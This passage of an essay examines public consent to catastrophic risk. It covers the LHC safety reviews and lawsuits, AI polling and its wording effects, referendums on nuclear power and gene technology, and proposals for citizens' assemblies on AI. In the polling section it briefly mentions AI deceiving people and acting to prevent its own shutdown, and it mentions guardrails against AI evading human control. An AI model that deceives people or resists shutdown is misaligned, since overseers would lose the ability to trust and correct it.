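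Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If 1,000 expected deaths were the most anyone should accept, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the 2008 report.

That number is the weakest part of their case, because an error in a safety paper doesn't make black holes dangerous. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need suitable extra dimensions, and black holes would have to lose their electric charge without evaporating through Hawking radiation, even though the two processes are most likely closely related. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all this far below 0.15%, but her estimate would rely on the same theories as the safety argument.

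The best defence against a flawed safety argument is to have several arguments that don't depend on each other. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's paper partly follows this approach, because its evidence from white dwarfs still counts if the theory of black hole evaporation is wrong. Ord and colleagues praised it for this but wanted people from outside physics to examine the remaining risk.

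### Who approved the LHC

CERN belongs to governments. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), each member state has one vote on CERN's council, which takes most decisions by simple majority. When the LHC started in 2008, CERN had 20 members, all European. The United States was an observer, and most of the world had no part in the decision. Only people in member states, such as Poland, could complain to a government of their own that had a vote.

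CERN's management commissioned both safety reports. Ellis and colleagues describe the 2003 report as the work of independent experts. Five physicists wrote the 2008 review, four from CERN's theory division and one from an institute in Moscow. Mangano, one of the four from CERN, also wrote the central paper on black holes with Giddings, who worked in California but was expecting to take up a visiting position at CERN. A committee of five other physicists then endorsed the review and called it "proof" that the machine was safe.

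It would have been hard to find qualified physicists with no connection to CERN, which claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. These physicists and their families also lived on Earth, so they had good reason not to destroy it. But their careers depended on the collider, and they were deciding how much evidence of safety was enough for everyone else.

They also decided how to describe the risk. CERN's chief scientific officer told the New Yorker in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability zero instead of very small. He worried that people hear "very small" as a real possibility, and explained that quantum mechanics allows even a tiny chance that a pen will fall through a table. Johnson replies that critics of the LHC wanted to know whether anyone could rule out particular mechanisms they had named, and weren't worried about that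 kind of chance.

In August 2008 Ellis told colleagues about an opinion poll in which most people thought the LHC wasn't worth the risk. CERN switched on the collider the following month.

### The lawsuits

Opponents tried to stop the LHC in several courts.

| Court | What the opponents wanted | Why they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss court in Zurich, 2008 | An order against CERN | CERN has immunity under a treaty |
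| Federal court in Hawaii, 2008 | An environmental study by the US government before the LHC ran | The US role was too small for the law to apply |
| US appeals court, 2010 | Reversal of the Hawaii decision | No standing |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | An emergency order to halt the start-up | The court gave no reasons |
| German Constitutional Court, 2010 | An order making Germany use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation | The complaint didn't show a coherent danger |

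Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner brought the Hawaii case without a lawyer, under a law that requires the US government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. Judge Helen Gillmor held that American money and equipment did not make the LHC such an action. She still took the claim seriously, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in the political process.

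The appeals court agreed with the result, but because the plaintiffs lacked standing. It found that the harm they feared was speculative and that the US government did not control CERN, so an American study would not have prevented the harm. Linus Pauling had also lost on standing when he sued over nuclear fallout.

An applicant named Goritschnig brought a case against Austria, a CERN member, at the European Court of Human Rights. In a brief email, the court turned down his request for an emergency order to stop the collider in the meantime. The refusal did not settle whether the experiment violated anyone's rights.

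The German court came closest to examining the physics. A woman named Schröter argued that the government had to protect her life, but the judges refused to take up her complaint because she had not explained coherently how the collisions would cause a disaster. They held that a general distrust of established science was not enough and that she had to give this explanation however large the feared harm. The judges were assessing how well she had argued her case, and neither they nor any of the other courts heard experts on whether the LHC was safe.

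Johnson thinks a court that did reach the physics would have struggled to decide the case. An American judge asked for an emergency order weighs the harm to each side and considers whether the claim raises serious questions. Stopping the LHC would have idled thousands of people and delayed important discoveries, but losing the Earth would be far worse, so the decision would depend on whether the physics raised a serious question. The judge might have to decide this within days, and Ellis doubted that even physicists from other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

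Expert witnesses wouldn't solve the problem, because nearly everyone who understood the paper had a personal interest in the outcome. Weighing harms against benefits wouldn't solve it either. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any benefit, so a judge who used this method would have to ban almost anything that someone claimed could end the world.

American courts sometimes stop an activity just because it is dangerous. In 1946 an appeals court sided with a railway that feared a coal mine would bring a mountainside down on its trains. The judges accepted that a disaster was unlikely but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also prohibit running the trains, since they too put lives at risk.

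Johnson suggests that judges who can't assess the science ask whether the reviewers' careers depended on the project, how complicated their argument was, and whether they said the same things when safety was not in dispute. A judge might also consider the laboratory's record. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets failed in a test because of a design mistake that four engineering reviews had missed.

This would help a judge decide how much to trust a safety report. But biased people can still be right, so the method works best as a reason to ask for a second opinion.

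### How far the precedent helps AI developers

CERN ran the LHC without asking the world's permission, and it was probably entitled to. Its best safety evidence, the ages of white dwarfs, came from outside the project, and astronomers with no stake in the LHC could check it. If the danger is as small as that evidence suggests, a farmer in Kenya takes a bigger risk whenever she crosses a road, so there was hardly anything for her to authorize.

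The precedent gives much weaker support for letting the people who run a project judge its safety alone. The physicists appear to have reached the right answer, but their assurances in 1999 contained errors that outsiders had to find. A review by people with no stake in the machine would have cost little compared with building it.

AI developers can't use the same defence, because some of them think the risk is large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning seriously. It responds to the objection that this would prohibit almost everything by saying that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A 10% chance of extinction, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, would mean 800 million expected deaths, compared with up to 120 under the bound that worried Kent.

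Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, which provides a natural test of collider safety. There is no similar test for superintelligence because, as far as anyone knows, none has ever existed. The nearest natural comparison may be the arrival of humans, which harmed many other species. Existing AI models provide some evidence, but the concern is about more capable ones, so relying on that evidence is like judging a collider's safety at high energy from how it runs at low energy.

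Someone who thinks the danger from AI is negligible could still appeal to the LHC. Yann LeCun, for example, might say that an AI apocalypse is as speculative as a killer strangelet. But he would need evidence comparable to the survival of white dwarfs in the collider case. It could not come from the developers, and it would have to hold even if their theories were wrong.

Ord and colleagues' formula also affects low estimates much more than high ones. If an estimate of 0.01%, such as Dean Ball's, had a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the chance of disaster in that case were 10%, the total risk would be about 0.11%, or eleven times the original estimate. The same correction would leave an estimate of 10% unchanged.

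AI developers can argue that AI might cure diseases, so delaying it could lead to preventable deaths. CERN had no comparable argument. Particle physics has produced some useful inventions, including the World Wide Web, but physicists generally concede that the experiments themselves bring no practical return, and the hope of finding the Higgs boson could not have justified even a small real risk of extinction. But a developer who cites AI's benefits to justify the risk is asking everyone to bear a real danger in exchange for them, rather than claiming that the risk is negligible. The collider cases offer no precedent for doing that without people's agreement.

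The physicists also learned that giving probabilities caused them trouble. After the dispute over RHIC, CERN avoided giving them for the LHC, and when a colleague praised Ellis for never mentioning probability in his talk, he replied, "Absolutely." Amodei and Hubinger have been more open, so the public knows more. If companies that admit to a 10% risk need permission and companies that keep quiet do not, executives will have a good reason to stop giving estimates. Requiring every frontier developer to undergo an outside assessment, and publishing the results, would remove that reason.

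## What opinion polls show about consent or refusal

CERN started its collider even though most people in one poll thought it wasn't worth the risk. Pollsters now often ask about advanced AI, at least in the United States, and most find that the public is wary. It isn't clear that people can give or refuse permission by answering a poll, though critics of the AI companies treat these results as a refusal.

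### Who is "bought in"

When the Future of Life Institute organized the Statement on Superintelligence, it also commissioned a poll to measure public support. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It told them that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. They then chose how development should proceed:

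- 64% were "not bought in". This group includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe.
- 16% were "bought in", because they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- 16% were somewhere in between.

"Not bought in" therefore combines people who reject superhuman AI outright with people who would accept it on a condition. People in the second group haven't refused, but they haven't consented either. The 64% figure is a fair count of people who don't accept development on its present terms, but not of people who want a permanent ban.

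Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI. The top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, and the companies developing AI came fourth. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, had found that more than half of 400 American registered voters wanted treaties, intergovernmental bodies or non-governmental organizations to manage the risks from advanced AI, while about 26% wanted technology companies to do it. People who choose scientists may expect them to establish whether a system is safe without wanting them to decide how much danger everyone else should bear.

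Answers varied with how much people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on which of 16 things AI could already do, and sorted the respondents by score.

| Score on the test | Share of adults | Not bought in | Bought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 72% | 13% |
| Moderate | 61% | 64% | 15% |
| Low | 15% | 49% | 23% |

People who scored low on the test of AI knowledge were also the only group whose first choice of decision-maker was the companies. These results suggest that Americans don't oppose superintelligence out of ignorance, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because the test included whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who suspects the worst of AI would get those questions right without knowing much about it, so the choice of questions partly explains the link between knowledge and caution. People who rated themselves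 as experts were more favourable. Of those who were bought in, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI.

### Whether the public wants a ban

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours mandatory safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels. The institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed.

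The institute also asked people to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. People preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

These answers are consistent because they compare a ban with different alternatives. A majority of likely voters would take a ban over having no rules, but only about a fifth prefer it to rules that they expect to work. A campaigner who quotes only the first result can say that the public wants a ban, and a lobbyist who quotes only the second can say that the public rejects one.

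Experts dispute whether such rules would work. The standards in the question required companies to build in guardrails that stop AI from evading human control or helping someone make a bioweapon. Respondents didn't have to consider whether anyone knows how to build those guardrails for a superintelligence. If nobody does, a law requiring them would amount to a ban until somebody learned how. The ban in the question covered every system more powerful than today's, so the 21% probably understates support for a ban on superintelligence alone.

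The institute found the same pattern when it asked about data centres. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was allowing one with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was allowing one with guardrails.

In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who liked only the pause could not support it separately. This may be why support was more than double the 30% in Bryson Gillette's poll who said nobody should ever build superhuman AI.

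The same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

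| Poll | What people could choose | Share who chose to stop or ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Bryson Gillette | Never developing superhuman AI, or several ways of developing it | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
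| Data for Progress | Supporting or opposing a pause combined with a permanent ban | 68% |

Most respondents favor a ban only when a poll offers no middle option. The evidence that the public opposes what the companies are doing is much stronger. In a second Bryson Gillette poll, of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

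### Polls by organizations with no campaign to run

Some of these pollsters worked for groups that want AI regulated, but organizations without that aim also find people worried. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-leaning firm, found the same share among 6,594 people in March. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which had recruited them by random sampling instead of letting them sign up.

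| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The February and September figures are almost identical, even though several AI researchers publicly warned of human extinction in the months between. The questions differed slightly, but opinion on speed doesn't seem to change much in response to the news.

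In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Americans also have little faith in anyone who might make the decision for them. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two thirds of the 2,064 adults polled doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Labow reports that 39% thought neither political party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Overruling the companies would be popular,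 but many people would still doubt the government's competence.

### What wording and sponsors change

Two polls taken two months apart gave different results on whether Americans are optimistic about AI. When Blue Rose Research asked how people felt about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. When The Economist and YouGov asked about AI's effects on society, 25% were optimistic and 51% pessimistic. The results may both be right, because someone can expect AI to develop impressively and still dread its effects on society.

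Some of people's answers are also hard to reconcile. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45% of Americans agreed that AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed that it will make life worse. But 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes. A company and a campaigner could both quote this survey accurately, one citing the expected benefits and the other the expected harms.

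A question can also make one answer very easy. In September 2025, a survey for the advocacy group Demand Progress (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving biological weapons and blackmail as examples, and 63% said yes. It would be odd to say no, since almost anything could be used dangerously. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). That is stronger evidence, because the question gave voters a reason to hurry.

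Poll sponsors tend to find a majority for whatever they already favour. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence banned until it is safe, and it describes a "clear mandate" for caution in its poll summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute favours standards and found a majority for them. A group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, found that voters want the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Few people would choose the second option. None of these organizations need have been dishonest, because a sponsor can get a favourable result just by choosing which options to offer.

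The published margins of error don't cover any of this. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which gives 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people and 3.1 for 1,007. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points because it weighted its answers to match the electorate, which reduced their precision to about that of a random sample of 545 people. Bryson Gillette also weighted its answers but reports 2.2 points, so its true margin is probably larger. Both reported margins are much smaller than the 42-point drop in support for a temporary ban when the alternative changed.

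### Outside the United States

American adults are about 3% of humanity, and people elsewhere may see AI differently. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. That is close to the American results, but the sponsor again wanted a ban.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate dozens of things that AI might do within ten years. On average, they thought it fairly unlikely that AI "destroys humanity" and somewhat likely that humans lose control of it. They also rated how good or bad each outcome would be, and gave AI that supervises people's private lives a worse score (−51%) than AI that destroys humanity (−43%). Hardly anyone would choose extinction over surveillance if they had to pick, so the scores probably reflect the quick impressions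 of people working through a long list, who find it hard to take the strangest items seriously.

Surveys that include China, India and African countries mostly ask more general questions. For the 2019 World Risk Poll, Gallup asked respondents in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China, 9% expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's online samples in countries such as China and India over-represent richer people in cities.

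These results should worry anyone who wants to use polls against AI developers, because a worldwide poll might favour the companies if people in the most populous countries are much more hopeful than Americans. But liking AI products is different from accepting a risk of extinction, and the World Risk Poll took place three years before ChatGPT existed. Neither survey shows what people in Lagos or Bihar would think about superintelligence after hearing that some of its developers put the chance of human extinction at 10%.

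### What risk people would accept

Almost no pollster seems to have asked people for their Faust parameter, the risk of extinction they would accept. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how likely and how damaging various AI disasters would be, and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were. Neither survey's answers show what risk people would accept. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might accept that risk for a cure for cancer, or might refuse even a 0.5% risk.

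Economists have tried to calculate an answer instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who decides for everyone and faces a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 70% or more of each year's consumption to remove that risk. If the value of extra consumption fell faster than logarithmic utility implies as people grew richer, the planner would give up almost everything or not build the technology at all. The calculation assumes preferences, so it can't replace asking people what they prefer.

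Asking people about this risk would be difficult, because they struggle with probabilities of this kind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, whose average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% in answer to a similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains much of the gap. People also tend to say 50% when they mean they don't know.

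The labels on the answers matter too. An essay called *Public opinion about existential risk* criticizes an earlier survey that labeled a 1 in 100 chance "No chance, almost no chance". If a pollster used that scale to ask about acceptable risk, people might accept "almost no chance" of extinction without noticing that it meant 80 million expected deaths.

Even a well-designed survey would produce a range of limits, not a single one. If the median respondent would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, half of the respondents would accept no more than that, and many of them might accept none. Still, if nearly everyone's limit were far below 10%, a developer who believed the risk was 10% couldn't claim that ordinary people shared its willingness to take that risk.

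### Whether a poll can record consent

Consent is something a person does, usually knowing that somebody will act on it. A man who tells a pollster that he would give a kidney to a stranger hasn't authorized a surgeon to take one, even if he meant it. He can still change his mind when he learns how long he would be off work. Similarly, someone who tells Bryson Gillette that companies should develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible hasn't permitted OpenAI to train a particular model. She doesn't know what the model would be or how dangerous OpenAI thinks it is, and she has no reason to think her answer will decide anything.

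A poll respondent can't consent for anyone else. A sample represents the public statistically, because its answers probably resemble everyone's, while a member of parliament represents people because they chose her to act for them. If all 1,007 respondents in the AI Policy Institute's survey had wanted superintelligence, AI companies would have learned something valuable about likely voters, but they would not have obtained those voters' permission.

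The same objections apply to refusal, since nobody in these surveys refused anything either. But a developer who needs permission doesn't have it until it is given, even if nobody has refused. Polls are therefore good for one purpose, testing claims that the public has already agreed or would agree if asked. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's ladder every weekend, assuming she doesn't mind. If she tells a friend that she does mind, she hasn't refused him, because he never asked her. But once he hears about it, he can't keep relying on that assumption.

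Lack of understanding also undermines consent more than refusal. A patient who doesn't understand an operation can't give informed consent to it, but she can refuse it for a poor reason or for none, and the surgeon still can't operate. So most respondents' limited knowledge of AI is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a poll as permission, and a smaller one for critics who say that permission is missing.

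A poll can't authorize a ban, which would also bind people who want superintelligence. A legislature would have to pass one, and a survey that leaves out a ban's downsides is weak support for passing it. Some opposition is also conditional. About a third of Bryson Gillette's respondents would accept superhuman AI once someone had confirmed that it was safe, so they would no longer count as opponents of a developer who met that condition.

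A poll showing public opposition counts against the companies, but a poll showing support can't count as permission, just as a candidate who leads in the polls still has to win the election. A defender of the companies might complain that this standard is rigged, and would be partly right. A supportive poll would still help, because it would weaken the charge that the companies are acting against the public's wishes, and it might persuade a government with the power to grant permission to do so.

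### What people do

The best defence of the companies is that people's behaviour contradicts what they tell pollsters. Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Regular users also view the industry more favourably. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 42% of those who supported superhuman AI used AI tools every day.

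Using a chatbot isn't consent to the risk of superintelligence, and polls give a further reason not to treat it as such. If people showed approval by using AI, approval should have risen with use. But in the same year that use rose, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found almost the same level of worry about AI among daily users (48%) as among all Americans (half).

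Critics have a harder time explaining why so few voters treat AI as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that a quarter of all voters think extinction likely but don't rank AI among their top two issues. That is more than nine in ten of those who think extinction likely. In the poll for Bores's group, AI came last on a list of 13 issues.

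One explanation is that many of these people don't really believe what they told the pollster. Somebody who thought her house would probably burn down would do more than mention it in a survey. If this is right, polls about extinction record a passing worry, and critics should be careful about calling it a refusal. But it isn't agreement either, because people can hardly have accepted a risk they have never thought seriously about.

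Another explanation is that people see no point in making AI a priority. Bryson Gillette found that 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while only 23% thought that governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. A voter who expects it to happen anyway, and trusts neither party to handle it, has good reason to vote on rent or health care instead. Voting on those issues doesn't mean the voter has accepted the risk from AI.

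## Referendums, citizens' assemblies and other ways of asking the public

A referendum, unlike a poll, usually decides an issue. Voters in several countries have used referendums to decide on technologies that many of them feared, and one American city gave much of the responsibility for such a decision to a board of residents.

### When people did decide

In 1976, while Austria was building its first nuclear power station at Zwentendorf near Vienna, the government began a campaign to explain the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign instead started a public argument, in which opponents published their own brochure and newspaper and large crowds demonstrated in 1977. On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on a law allowing nuclear power, which would have let the finished plant start up. They rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, or about 30,000 votes, on a turnout of 64%. Parliament banned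 nuclear power the next month, and the plant, which cost the equivalent of about €1.4 billion, has never operated. Some politicians tried to reverse the ban, but their efforts faded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

In March 1980 Swedes chose among three plans, all of which promised to phase out nuclear power. One plan, which won 38.7% of the vote, would have closed the six working reactors within ten years. The other two allowed up to 12 reactors to run in the meantime. The one that also promised public ownership of power stations won 39.1%, and the other won 18.9%. Because no plan would have kept nuclear power for good, the result doesn't show how many Swedes wanted that. The vote wasn't binding, though every party in parliament had promised to respect it. Sweden aimed to close its reactors by 2010, abandoned that goal in 2009 and still gets about 30% of its electricity from nuclear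 power.

Swiss citizens can force a national vote by collecting 100,000 signatures. In June 1998 they voted on whether to ban patents on genetically modified organisms and research on genetically modified animals. Two years earlier, more than 70% of people with an opinion had told pollsters they rejected gene technology. On the tenth anniversary of Chernobyl, supporters of the ban ran advertisements comparing gene technology to nuclear power. A group set up by pharmaceutical companies answered with posters of sick children, and four of the country's five Nobel laureates held a press conference against the ban. The ban lost by two to one on a turnout of 41%. The research stayed legal, but in 2005 voters backed a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has repeatedly extended.

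In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The city council suspended all such research and appointed the Cambridge Experimental Review Board to assess the danger to residents. The suspension lasted three months according to Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, and six according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history in German. The board's nine members, who included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor, spent five months cross-examining experts on both sides.

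In January 1977 the board recommended stricter conditions than the federal guidelines. The council turned its advice into a law that banned research needing the highest level of containment and put the rest under local supervision. The city accidentally repealed the law in 1978. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about moving there. Biogen wanted clear rules and helped to restore them. According to Scheffler, about 90 communities around Boston had similar rules by 2024, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world.

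The Cambridge board is good evidence that ordinary residents can judge a technical danger if they have time and can question experts. It is weaker evidence that they could accept a danger on everyone's behalf, because the council had asked the board only about hazards to the people of Cambridge. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee pointed out that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to play down the city's special claim, but his remark also implied that Cambridge could not settle the matter alone.

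### Proposals for AI

Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at the Daily Maverick, wants a vote on AI but admits that he has no idea what question to put on the ballot. Häggström's proposal, elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign, avoids that difficulty because voters would choose between parties. But elections also cover other issues, such as taxes and hospitals. Mousicos suggested just before the American midterms of November 2026 that superintelligence might affect how people voted, but few voters in that year's polls ranked AI among their main concerns. A party that did win on the issue would still have a mandate from only one country.

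Other proposals rely on citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for using them for AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore set out a fuller plan in August 2026. According to Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the world may not have time to begin with assemblies, so she would proceed in three stages:

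1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online and revise it.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly approves, amends or replaces the result.

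Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final document would bind governments only by making it embarrassing to ignore. Landemore concedes that the chatbot stage would leave out many people and that the companies running it have an interest in the outcome. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This defence is fair for an imperfect charter but weak for a decision to accept extinction risk, because there might be no later generations to correct it.

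In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose an assembly to help set the speed of development. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare instead. Similarly, they argue, developers and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to racing but don't trust one another to keep to it. Evaluators hired by the companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want a witness independent of companies and states. An assembly might supply that trust, though it would still depend on technical inspectors to detect cheating.

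*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests narrower roles for citizens' assemblies. One assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, when there would be no time to consult anyone. Another could judge afterwards whether the officials had acted legitimately.

The most demanding proposal comes from Extinction Bounties, a website about deterring catastrophic risks. Its anonymous author thinks people who believe that AI should replace humanity must persuade well over 99% of humankind before taking any irreversible step. The author also wants a democratic decision on any proposal that would endanger the species, which would include one from a developer who hopes that everyone survives.

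### How a world vote would run

No one has organized a worldwide referendum, but the national votes show where the difficulties would arise.

Austrians voted on whether to permit nuclear power, so a "no" kept the plant closed. A vote on superintelligence could likewise ask, "Should anyone be allowed to build superintelligence if independent scientists put the risk of human extinction below one in a million?" A tie would then not grant permission. But a voter who wanted a stricter limit, or who distrusted the scientists, would have to vote against the whole proposal. Adding options would help her but could produce a result as unclear as Sweden's, where no plan won a majority.

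An electorate of all adults, nearly six billion people, would be a reasonable starting point, since everyone is at risk. Because of the boundary problem, though, somebody would have to choose the electorate before the vote. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and more than two billion children would have no vote.

If turnout in a global referendum were 64%, as it was in Austria, a bare majority would be only about 32% of the world's adults. Switzerland requires constitutional initiatives to win a majority of both voters and cantons. A similar rule, with countries or regions in place of cantons, would stop a few populous countries from accepting the risk for the rest. A minimum turnout can let opponents defeat a proposal by staying at home. In 2008, 91% of Lithuanians who voted wanted to keep their old nuclear power station running, but the referendum failed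 because turnout was only 48%.

A 99% threshold would be close to a ban. One percent of the world's adults is nearly 60 million people, and probably that many would vote no to almost anything. In Austria 2.3% of ballots were blank or invalid, so if those counted against the proposal, they could have defeated it even if every valid vote had been in favour. Someone who thinks nobody may ever accept this risk could reasonably favour such a threshold, but it would be more honest to argue for that view openly.

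Suppose that in a global referendum, China's government reported that all of its roughly 1.1 billion adults had voted yes, and 64% of adults elsewhere voted. The proposal could pass with support from about 32% of voters outside China. If the government reported that they had all voted no, the proposal would need about 68%. Outside organizers would have to run the vote in countries without free elections, as the United Nations did in East Timor in 1999, when it chose independence from Indonesia. Indonesia had agreed to that vote, but militias backed by its army still destroyed much of the territory afterwards. An easier precaution would be to count the world's votes with and without the countries whose results were in doubt, and to treat the proposal as approved only if it passed both ways.

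The Austrian vote decided whether a particular law would take effect, and parliament obeyed. There is no world parliament to carry out a world vote, so governments would have to sign a treaty beforehand promising to enforce the result. A "no" in only one country would protect its people much less than an enforced worldwide "no". The Czech Republic later opened a nuclear power station at Temelín, near the Austrian border, despite Austrian protests. While Cambridge was restricting recombinant DNA research, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took important experiments to a British government laboratory. An AI company could likewise move its next training run to a country that had voted yes or hadn't voted.

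A "no" could also be temporary. If the question came back every ten years, supporters of superintelligence could lose nine votes and still get their way by winning the tenth. Requiring two successful votes several years apart would give people a chance to reconsider before the decision became irreversible.

### What organizers have asked people about AI

Companies and governments have already consulted the public about AI, sometimes on a large scale. Landemore describes several of these exercises, including OpenAI's grant programme for collecting democratic input, which she advised.

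| Exercise | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect public views on how AI should behave |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | How chatbots should treat users and their data |
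| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 residents | Fraudulent online adverts made with AI |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for |

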